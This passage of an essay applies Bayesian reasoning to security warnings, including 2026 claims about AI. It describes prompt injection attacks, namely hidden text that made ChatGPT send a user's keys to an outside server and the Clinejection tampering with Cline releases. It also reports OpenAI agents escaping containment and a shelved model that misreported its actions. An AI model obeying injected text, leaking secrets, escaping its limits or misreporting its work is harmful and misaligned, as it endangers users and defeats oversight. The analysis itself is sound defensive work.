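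Silence is also harder to interpret when a company may not have tested its product. *Multi-Sender Disclosure with Costs* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2026) includes this possibility in its model, and a simplified version shows the effect. Suppose that buyers think a device has a 70 per cent chance of being secure, that half of manufacturers have commissioned a reliable test, and that only those with good results publish. If a manufacturer publishes nothing, buyers should lower their belief to 54 per cent. If only a tenth of manufacturers have commissioned a test, belief falls only to 68 per cent, so companies that rarely test their products lose little by staying quiet. If buyers know that every manufacturer has commissioned a test, silence proves that the device is insecure.

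The paper mainly examines what happens when a second source joins the first. When publishing evidence is expensive or gives secrets to rivals, each source publishes less because the other exists, and the decision maker can end up worse off with two sources than with one, even if the two want opposite things. A source with good evidence may stay silent because it expects the other's evidence, on average, to correct the unfavourable impression that silence creates. When hiding evidence is expensive instead, each source's openness encourages the other's. The paper mentions that American regulators fined Honda $70 million in January 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims over 11 years. The result suggests that penalties for concealment would make a second opinion more useful.

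There are other reasons why having more advisers is not always better. Thordal-Le Quement models a person who pays to consult experts one after another and cannot tell which are biased. Biased experts imitate unbiased ones to discourage the person from seeking another opinion, and the person can be worse off when more experts are available or consultations are cheaper. In their slides *Sequential Versus Simultaneous Disclosure*, Hu and Sobel (2018) compare asking advisers in turn with asking them separately, so that none knows what the others reported. They conclude that asking in turn will not be better, though it need not be worse. A company that wants two quotes on its security is therefore safer keeping each consultant's findings from the other.

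### When a doubtful warning is worth acting on

A precaution can be worth taking even if the threat is unlikely. Quiggin's test for the year 2000 repairs works for any precaution. The precaution is worth taking when the probability of the threat is higher than the cost of the precaution divided by the avoidable loss.

In this example, a threat would cost a firm $100,000, and a repair would prevent the whole loss. The starting belief is again 10 per cent. It rises to 47 per cent after a warning from someone with no motive to exaggerate, or to 17 per cent after a warning from someone who has one.

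| Cost of the repair | Belief needed to justify it | Disinterested source warns | Interested source warns |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5,000 | 5% | Repair, as the firm should have done already | Repair, as the firm should have done already |
| $15,000 | 15% | Repair | Repair |
| $30,000 | 30% | Repair | Do not repair |
| $60,000 | 60% | Do not repair | Do not repair |

The discount for motive changes the firm's decision at $30,000 but not at $15,000. At $15,000, the firm should act on the vendor's claim even though it is probably false, so arguing about the vendor's honesty would waste time.

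If the repair cost $30,000, the firm could also pay for a test. Without one, it would not make the repair and would expect to lose about $17,400, which is 17.4 per cent of $100,000. With the laboratory test described earlier, it would repair only after a positive result. It would then expect to spend about $5,200 on repairs and lose about $3,500 to threats the test missed. The test would therefore be worth up to about $8,700, provided the result came before any attack.

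A source with a stake in the outcome can distort every number in this rule. If a vendor claims a loss of $1 million where the true figure is $100,000, a 17 per cent belief seems to justify spending $174,000. A source free to name any loss can justify almost any purchase, so discounting only the probability is not enough. The avoidable loss is also smaller than the total loss when the remedy works badly, and it can be negative, as it would have been for some heart patients who unplugged their monitors. A cheaper remedy may do the same job, as the free removal tool did for the Michelangelo virus. People facing deaths or bankruptcy may reasonably act at a lower probability than the rule suggests, because it treats a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 million as no worse than ten losses of $100,000.

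Anyone who follows the rule will respond to many false alarms. At $15,000, the firm would be right to act on every warning from the source with a motive to exaggerate, even though 83 per cent of them would be false.

### What people do with a disclosed motive

People could use these rules only if they knew the source's interest and corrected for it by the right amount. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (2005), Daylian Cain, George Loewenstein and Don Moore tested whether people make that correction. Participants guessed the value of jars of coins that they had seen only briefly and from a distance. Advisers who could study the jars closely suggested a figure to each participant. Some advisers earned more when the guess was accurate, while others earned more when it was high. In some of the pairs where the adviser gained from a high guess, the guesser knew how the adviser earned money.

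Advisers rewarded for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those rewarded for high guesses suggested about $20 when their interest was secret and about $24 when the guesser knew of it. Guessers who knew discounted the advice by about $6 instead of about $3, but because the advice was $4 higher, their final guesses were still about $1 higher than those of people who had been told nothing. The researchers thought disclosure made advisers feel free to exaggerate, both because they had given fair warning and because they expected guessers to discount their advice.

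Disclosure both revealed and changed the likelihood ratio in Bayes' rule. A reader who learns of a vendor's interest should therefore ask how often vendors give false warnings after disclosing their interest, since disclosure may make false warnings more common. The experiment used coins in a jar, a task very different from computer security, and its advisers didn't risk losing a client for bad advice, as a consultant may.

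Later work by some of the same researchers found further effects of disclosure, both good and bad. *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sunita Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) found that people trusted advice less after the adviser disclosed a conflict of interest but felt more pressure to follow it, since refusing would imply that the adviser was corrupt. The pressure eased when someone else disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private. *Nothing to Declare* (Sah and Loewenstein, 2014) found that advisers who could avoid a conflict were more likely to do so if they would otherwise have to disclose it.

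### Whether false alarms make people stop listening

False alarms lower compliance in laboratory experiments. James Bliss, Richard Gilson and John Deaton (1995) had people work on a demanding task while alarms sounded, of which 25, 50 or 75 per cent were genuine. Most participants answered alarms about as often as the alarms were true. Under the decision rule, matching responses to the rate of true alarms in this way is usually a mistake. If an answer is worthwhile whenever the chance of a real emergency exceeds 15 per cent, people should answer every alarm in a system that is right 25 per cent of the time. Those who answer only a quarter of the alarms will miss three-quarters of the emergencies.

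Evidence from real disasters is less consistent. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties* (2009), Kevin Simmons and Daniel Sutter compared American tornadoes in areas with different records of false warnings. A rise of one standard deviation (a typical difference between areas) in the share of false warnings was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths and 14 to 32 per cent more expected injuries. Areas with many false warnings may also differ in ways the researchers could not measure. In *Crying Wolf* (1998), Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter studied coastal residents in the Carolinas who had faced evacuation orders for two hurricanes in the summer of 1996. They found that the earlier false alarm had little influence on whether people left for the later storm.

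The difference may lie in what people can see for themselves. A hurricane takes days to arrive, so residents can follow the forecasts and watch their neighbours leave. A tornado warning gives them minutes and little to check it against. Most security warnings are similarly hard to check, since the public cannot see a computer infection spreading, although they usually leave more time to respond.

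Jared LeClerc and Susan Joslyn tested a possible remedy in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather-Related Decision Making* (2015). Participants decided each night whether to pay for salting a town's roads, using a temperature forecast and a computer's recommendation that was sometimes a false alarm. Slightly reducing the number of false alarms did not significantly change whether people followed the advice, but telling them the probability of freezing improved their decisions.

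## Judging security professionals' claims about AI

Security professionals seldom give probabilities for their claims about AI, so listeners have to estimate them. The claims fall into four kinds: AI products can be attacked, attackers will use AI, AI agents cannot be reliably contained, and advanced AI could cause a catastrophe. Each kind benefits different people, and the evidence ranges from working demonstrations to almost nothing testable.

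### AI products can be attacked

In August 2025 Bruce Schneier described an attack on ChatGPT by the researcher Michael Bargury. Bargury hid instructions in a shared document, in white text too small for a person to notice. When the user asked for a meeting summary, ChatGPT followed the hidden instructions, searched the user's files for access keys and sent them to an outside server. Specialists call this prompt injection. Schneier (2025) concluded in *We Are Still Unable to Secure LLMs from Malicious Inputs* that "we have zero agentic AI systems that are secure against these attacks."

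Companies that sell protection for AI systems benefit if people believe this, and Bargury co-founded one of them, Zenity. Schneier gains attention, but he was advising people to stop and think before deploying AI agents, which doesn't promote a product. He repeated the warning in *Abusing Notion’s AI Agent for Data Theft*, where he called himself "basically an optimist about AI technology".

The best independent check comes from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, where a technical director publishes under the name David C. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, he compared prompt injection with an old attack in which someone types a database command into a web form. Programmers can stop that attack by telling the database which part of a request is data. A language model has no such division, because it only predicts the next fragment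 of text from everything before it. He thought it very possible that nobody would ever fully prevent prompt injection, and told readers to beware of products that claim to "stop" it. Schneier's "zero" covers more systems than anyone could test, but David C's explanation of the cause makes it believable.

The closest past case is the insecure connected devices that Schneier warned about in 2014, which manufacturers also sold with a known weakness before anyone made them fix it. Camera makers could have removed their default passwords, but AI developers do not know how to remove this flaw. David C recommended limiting what an AI system is allowed to do, so that tricking it achieves little.

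### Attackers will use AI

When CrowdStrike published its annual threat report in February 2026, Adam Meyers, who runs its operations against hacking groups, said, "This is an AI arms race." In the headline of its press release, CrowdStrike (2026) announced that "AI-enabled attacks" had surged by 89 per cent, but in the text it gave that figure for activity by "AI-enabled adversaries". As in the paper that attributed 80 per cent of ransomware to AI, an attack could count because of who carried it out, even if AI played no part in it.

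A chart in CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report Executive Summary* (2026) lists four groups that used AI, whose incidents rose by 109, 134, 16 and 88 per cent. One of them, Renaissance Spider, used AI to translate its lures. Better translation may have brought it more victims, but the chart doesn't show how much of the rise came from translation. Busier groups also leave more traces, so investigators are more likely to notice their use of AI.

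Meyers called breakout time "the clearest signal" of change. This is the time an intruder takes to move from the first computer to others on the network. According to CrowdStrike's *2026 Global Threat Report* (2026), the average among criminals fell from 98 minutes in 2021 to 84, 62, 48 and then 29 minutes in 2025. The latest drop was proportionally the largest (about 40 per cent), which fits his explanation. But the decline began before ChatGPT came out, and the company found that 82 per cent of its detections in 2025 involved no malware, as happens when an intruder logs in with a stolen password.

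CrowdStrike gains directly from alarm, and the foreword to its report ends by recommending a single security platform, the kind of product it sells. Its claims were more careful than those in the 80 per cent paper, however. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI-powered Cyber-Attacks Up Significantly in the Last Year, Warns CrowdStrike* reports CrowdStrike's finding that attackers mostly used AI to improve existing methods. The company also conceded that LameHug, a Russian espionage program that uses a language model to operate, was not meaningfully more effective than ordinary malware.

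Nobody outside the company has checked the 89 per cent. Bloomberg Opinion's *Fears of an AI cyber apocalypse are a bit premature* cites Google's finding that vulnerability disclosures roughly doubled over the first half of 2026, while hackers had exploited only about 0.2 per cent of them. That is mildly reassuring, but the percentage would halve if disclosures doubled and the number of exploited flaws stayed the same. In ITPro's *Are AI cyber threats overhyped?* (2026), Jamie Collier of Google's threat intelligence group called automating routine work attackers' most obvious use of AI and "probably the most boring". He added that investigators would not fully see much of it, because attackers may run their own models.

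### AI agents cannot be reliably contained

In an essay that Willison (2025) quoted in October, Schneier and the computer scientist Barath Raghavan wrote of large language models (LLMs), "Security requires boundaries, but LLMs dissolve boundaries." They argued that a model cannot mark some text as more trustworthy than other text, and that a hidden instruction can persist in an agent's memory and corrupt its later work.

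Their argument concerns agents that an attacker has misled. In 2026, agents also crossed boundaries with no attacker involved, as when OpenAI's test agents broke into Hugging Face. In September, another OpenAI agent found a gap in the company's network restrictions and queried a public chatbot, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*.

The developers' admissions and the outside investigation of the Hugging Face attack give this claim better support than most warnings get. They show that containment has failed several times, but not that it cannot work. Some of the failures came from badly configured tests or gaps in a filter, which engineers can fix. Judging how reliable containment is would require knowing how many agents stayed inside their limits and how hard they tried to get out.

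Companies that sell containment tools gain from the claim. Digital Trends' *OpenAI pulls the plug on GPT-6.1 Astra launch after safety tests* mentions two new products from the chip maker Nvidia that might help. The pacemaker warning is the nearest parallel, because a safeguard people relied on failed and the scale of the danger was uncertain. But St. Jude denied the flaw, which is not known to have harmed any patient, while OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked a real company.

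### Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe

The most widely read warning of this kind in 2026 came from Jacob Coxon, an AI researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September and wrote that AI developers sincerely think their technology "could kill us all by the end of the decade". Two security professionals were sceptical of such predictions in ITPro's *AI risk decoded*. Daryl Flack, a partner at Avella Security, warned against treating controlled demonstrations as evidence that AI systems are about to act at scale beyond human control. Mark Molyneux of Commvault, which sells data protection, said that an AI agent that ordered a nuclear launch would still face physical barriers to carrying it out.

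Flack's distinction is sound, though agents were already operating outside controlled conditions when he made it. The 2015 blackout in Ukraine supports Molyneux's point about physical barriers, since engineers ended it by closing circuit breakers by hand. But that point only covers an AI system acting alone. People can get past physical barriers, and an AI system might help, persuade or pay them to do so.

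AI developers may gain if people believe their products are powerful enough to be catastrophic, and lose if governments respond with strict rules. No one can independently check the catastrophe before it happens, but researchers can test some of the conditions for it, such as whether agents escape or conceal what they have done. The claim most resembles the cyber doom forecasts, which also described a chain of events in which only the early steps had occurred. Unlike most of those forecasters, Coxon gave a date, but waiting until the end of the decade to see whether he was right would be useless as a precaution.

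### The case for a heavy discount

Computer Weekly's *AI claims are cheap* describes a familiar sales pitch, in which attackers are using AI and a company that does not buy the vendor's AI will fall behind. The article says the pitch has "a grain of truth", but that vendors often use it to rush buyers into tools that have not reduced risk in the buyer's setting. Company boards ask about AI and security chiefs feel pressure to "do something with AI", which gives buyers reasons to go along with the pitch.

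Some evidence suggests that vendors overstate what their AI security tools can do. Help Net Security's *AI SOC vendors are selling a future that production deployments haven't reached* (2026) summarises findings by Anton Chuvakin of Google Cloud and Oliver Rochford, co-founder of Aunoo AI, from more than 30 vendor briefings and from interviews with people who use AI to investigate security alerts. Vendors promised investigations without human analysts, while customers mostly used the tools to summarise alerts and draft reports. When a tool disappointed, vendors tended to say that the customer was not ready for AI. Google Cloud competes with some of these vendors, so Chuvakin had a stake in the matter, but buyers could test the claims he criticised for themselves.

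AI developers can also profit from fear. Paul Furtado, a Gartner analyst, explained how in an interview for ITmedia's *深まる先端AIモデルのサイバー攻撃能力への懸念*. A company worried about Anthropic's Mythos model has to pay Anthropic to try it, and pays again if it adopts the model. Furtado still considered the threat real, and according to the article, third parties had confirmed what such models can do.

### The case against it

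*AI Vendor Threat Research And Cybersecurity's Cynicism Problem*, by the research firm Forrester, defends AI developers who publish reports on how criminals misuse their products. It argues that security teams who dismiss these reports as hype become complacent and miss useful information. It points out that outsiders would have had no evidence of the 2025 hacking campaign without Anthropic's report. Forrester accepts that the reports are marketing, meant to show customers that the developer catches and stops criminals.

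Forrester gives no example of an organisation that came to harm because it ignored such a report. It also has a financial interest, since it sells advice on AI. It even suggests using the reports as "ammo" to win bigger security budgets, which is the behaviour that makes practitioners cynical. But its main argument survives these objections, because a security team that ignores its only source of information, even an interested one, is left with what it believed before.

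Both arguments can be right, because they concern different parts of a warning. Computer Weekly describes a sales pitch that uses an accepted threat to sell a particular product, while Forrester mostly defends the news that the attacks happened. Forrester also notes that attackers mainly use AI to speed up old tricks. If that is right, security teams need better password checks and faster repairs, which they probably needed already. These measures are often cheap enough to justify even if a team heavily discounts the warning. Forrester's suggestion that teams test their own defences against the attacks described is better still, because they don't have to rely on the vendor's word.

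### Who gains from playing AI risk down

People who play down threats can also have something to sell. Snehal Antani is the chief executive of Horizon3, which sells automated tests of company networks. In Kantrowitz's *Why AI Hackers Still Fall for Simple Traps*, a conversation that Horizon3 sponsored, he called much of the alarm about AI hacking "fearmongering" that was "absolutely unfounded". He cited Horizon3's research on decoys, such as fake passwords that alert defenders when an intruder uses them. Expert human hackers fell for the decoys 37 per cent of the time and AI models 92 per cent, often after remarking that they might be traps. The finding is plausible, since the British simulations that Mythos completed had no defenders. It could soon be out of date if developers train their models to avoid decoys.

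Selena Larson of Proofpoint, a company known for email security, said in November 2026 that the promise of AI making attackers better, faster and stronger was "marketing nonsense". In Infosecurity Magazine's *Hackers' Overreliance on AI Can Result in Weaker Cyber-Attacks* (2026), she describes a gang whose phishing emails got worse after it adopted AI, with subjects that did not match the attachments and sometimes no message at all. Her view carries more weight because it contradicts much of her own industry. But her conclusion that defence will stay the same suits a company with established products. Her examples also favour her view, because clumsy AI-written emails are easier to recognise than good ones, which look like a person wrote them.

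Companies that sell AI have the clearest motive to offer reassurance, since fear of attacks slows sales and invites regulation. Schneier accused most of them of pretending that prompt injection did not exist. Their customers have a less obvious motive to accept that reassurance, since a manager who has just put an AI agent in charge of the company's email will not want to hear that a stranger's message could control it. Before 2000, managers could avoid blame by paying for every precaution, but now they may be blamed for adopting AI too slowly, which can push them towards taking the risk.

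Sceptics can also become attached to their position. Someone who has built a following by exposing hype loses face by admitting that a warning was right, and followers may prefer another debunking. It is also easy to keep repeating an opinion formed by testing last year's models, although the models have changed. A person who calls every AI warning hype provides as little information as a vendor who calls every threat critical. Schneier is more informative than either, because he has both warned about prompt injection and doubted Anthropic's claims about Mythos.

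### Statements and acts that cost something

Coxon anticipated the charge of self-interest, writing, "This is not a marketing stunt." Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that Coxon had worked at Anthropic for four months and would have received his first shares after six. He told her that he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up" the company's valuation. According to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all' gave up*, he wrote of Anthropic and his previous employer, OpenAI, that "neither company is acting responsibly".

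He still owned shares in OpenAI. Criticizing the company might lower their value, but a belief that AI is very powerful might raise it. His post also had more than 115 million views within days, and fame can be worth money. When he resigned, these gains were uncertain, but the loss of the shares was definite. He told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety but feared what competition would make it do later. This admission weakened his case, which makes the rest of his account more credible.

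Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on keeping AI systems to their intended goals, then replied publicly that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). Few companies would welcome that from a current manager. But Anthropic presents itself as the cautious developer, so he may have risked little by being frank, and his team's work matters more if the problem is unsolved.

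A company's warnings can also go against its commercial interests. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it was pausing training and other work in which its most capable models used outside tools. A few days later it shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Rai (2026) reports in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorised tasks and telling users what it had done.

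Acts like these are stronger evidence than words because a company without a real problem would rarely accept the losses involved. Suppose that a developer whose model has a serious fault expresses concern 90 per cent of the time, and that one whose model is sound does so 60 per cent of the time, because concern looks responsible. An expression of concern then has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raises a 30 per cent belief that the model is faulty to 39 per cent. Suppose also that a developer shelves a faulty model 30 per cent of the time and a sound one only 2 per cent of the time. Shelving then has a likelihood ratio of 15 and raises the same 30 per cent belief to 87 per cent. Most faulty models would still go on sale under these assumptions.

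The 2 per cent assumption is questionable because OpenAI had other reasons to look careful. A Senate subcommittee was to hold a hearing on rogue AI agents that week, and Florida's attorney general had been suing the company since June. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the news came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. Shelving the model also cost OpenAI less than it seemed, since GPT-6 Astra was already on sale and the company hoped to reuse the shelved model's base in later products. A model that misreports its work would have annoyed customers anyway, so OpenAI may have cited safety when the product was simply not ready.

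Most of these motives explain why OpenAI announced the decision as it did. They explain less well why it would invent bad test results for its own model, so the fault is probably real. It is harder to judge how serious the fault was. Jain said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations, but the published accounts do not identify the evaluations.

Coxon's decision to give up his shares shows that he was sincere, not that he was right, since he would have lost as much if he were mistaken. OpenAI had tested the model it shelved, but nobody has been able to run a comparable test of claims about the end of the decade.

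### Motive and competence

Security professionals can be sincere and still speak outside their expertise. This calls for a separate discount, which should be larger for claims about catastrophe than for claims about attacks on AI products.

| Claim | What a speaker needs to know | Discount for a security professional's competence |
|---|---|---|
| AI products can be attacked | How to break into a system and prove it | Small |
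| Attackers will use AI | What attackers do now, and how fast AI is improving | Small for the present, larger for forecasts |
| AI agents cannot be reliably contained | How to isolate software, and how trained models behave when something blocks them | Moderate |
| Advanced AI could cause a catastrophe | What future models can do, and how armies, economies and governments would respond | Large |

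A motive to exaggerate is a reason to discount only a person's warnings, whereas a lack of competence is a reason to discount their reassurances too. Suppose a disinterested speaker who knows little about a subject warns of 50 per cent of real threats and 40 per cent of imaginary ones. If a listener thinks a threat is 10 per cent likely to be real, the speaker's warning should raise that only to 12 per cent, and a reassurance should lower it only to 8 or 9 per cent.

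Flack and Molyneux's views on extinction therefore deserve the same discount for limited expertise as a security professional's prediction of it. Their remarks about physical controls and test conditions deserve a smaller discount, because those subjects are closer to their work. Coxon had spent three years on the early stage of training, in which models learn from vast amounts of text. That experience qualifies him to describe how models behave in a laboratory, but much less to say whether humanity could stop one.

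Discounting claims only for motive leads to odd results. A security consultant with no AI products to sell would seem a better judge of AI catastrophe than an AI researcher with shares in a developer, simply because the consultant has nothing to gain.

### Two claims from 2026

CrowdStrike's 89 per cent figure and a warning by Adnan Khan show how the likelihood-ratio rule applies to claims from a vendor and an independent researcher.

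Khan examined Cline, a popular AI coding tool. In December 2025, its developers had put an AI agent in charge of sorting users' problem reports. In *Clinejection*, written under the name adnanthekhan (2026), he reported that anyone with an account on GitHub, the site where Cline keeps its code, could use prompt injection to tamper with the versions of Cline sent to users. According to the timeline in *Agent Compromised by Agent To Deploy an Agent*, his last email to the developers, on 7 February, went unanswered. He published on 9 February, and they removed the faulty parts about 30 minutes later.

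Khan stood to gain a reputation, and perhaps work, from reporting the flaw. But he described it in enough detail for others to check it in Cline's public code, so a false report would have damaged his reputation.

The claim to test for CrowdStrike is that AI was a main reason the groups it labelled "AI-enabled" attacked more in 2025. Some attackers undoubtedly use AI. For Khan, the claim is that the flaw existed as he described it. Both claims start at an assumed probability of 30 per cent, so any difference between them comes from the evidence. The other percentages are also assumptions.

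| Evidence | Chance if the claim is true | Chance if it is false | Likelihood ratio | Belief afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike publishes the 89 per cent | 95% | 70% | 1.4 | 37% |
| CrowdStrike concedes that AI mostly improved old methods | 30% | 60% | 0.5 | 23% |
| Khan publishes a detailed account | 60% | 3% | 20 | 90% |
| Cline's developers remove the faulty parts at once | 80% | 20% | 4 | 97% |

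The 70 per cent figure reflects how CrowdStrike counted. The total would rise whenever the labelled groups had a busy year, whatever the cause, and a company that sells protection would want to publish it. If the figure were 40 per cent, belief would rise to 50 per cent after the headline and fall to 34 per cent after the concession. With either figure, the concession cancels most or all of what the headline added, because the company had less reason to make the concession than to publish the headline.

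Khan's result depends less on the assumptions. Even if researchers published such detailed accounts of 15 per cent of imaginary flaws, belief would reach 63 per cent after his post and 87 per cent after the repair. The repair has a modest likelihood ratio because developers might sensibly switch off a suspect feature before finding out whether the report was true.

On 17 February somebody published an unauthorised version of Cline that installed another AI agent, OpenClaw, on the computers of programmers who updated during the next eight hours. Snyk's *How “Clinejection” Turned an AI Bot into a Supply Chain Attack* (2026) attributes this to an unknown actor exploiting the flaw that Khan had disclosed. Removing the faulty parts had evidently not been enough, perhaps because the attacker had already stolen the keys needed to publish a new version. The timeline attributes test messages on 31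 January to the attacker, who may therefore not have learned of the flaw from Khan's post.

Henrik Plate of Endor Labs rated the overall impact as low because OpenClaw was not malicious and the installation did not start its background service (The Hacker News, 2026). Endor Labs sells protection against this type of attack, so his assessment went against the company's commercial interest. An intruder with worse intentions could have distributed something far more harmful by the same route.
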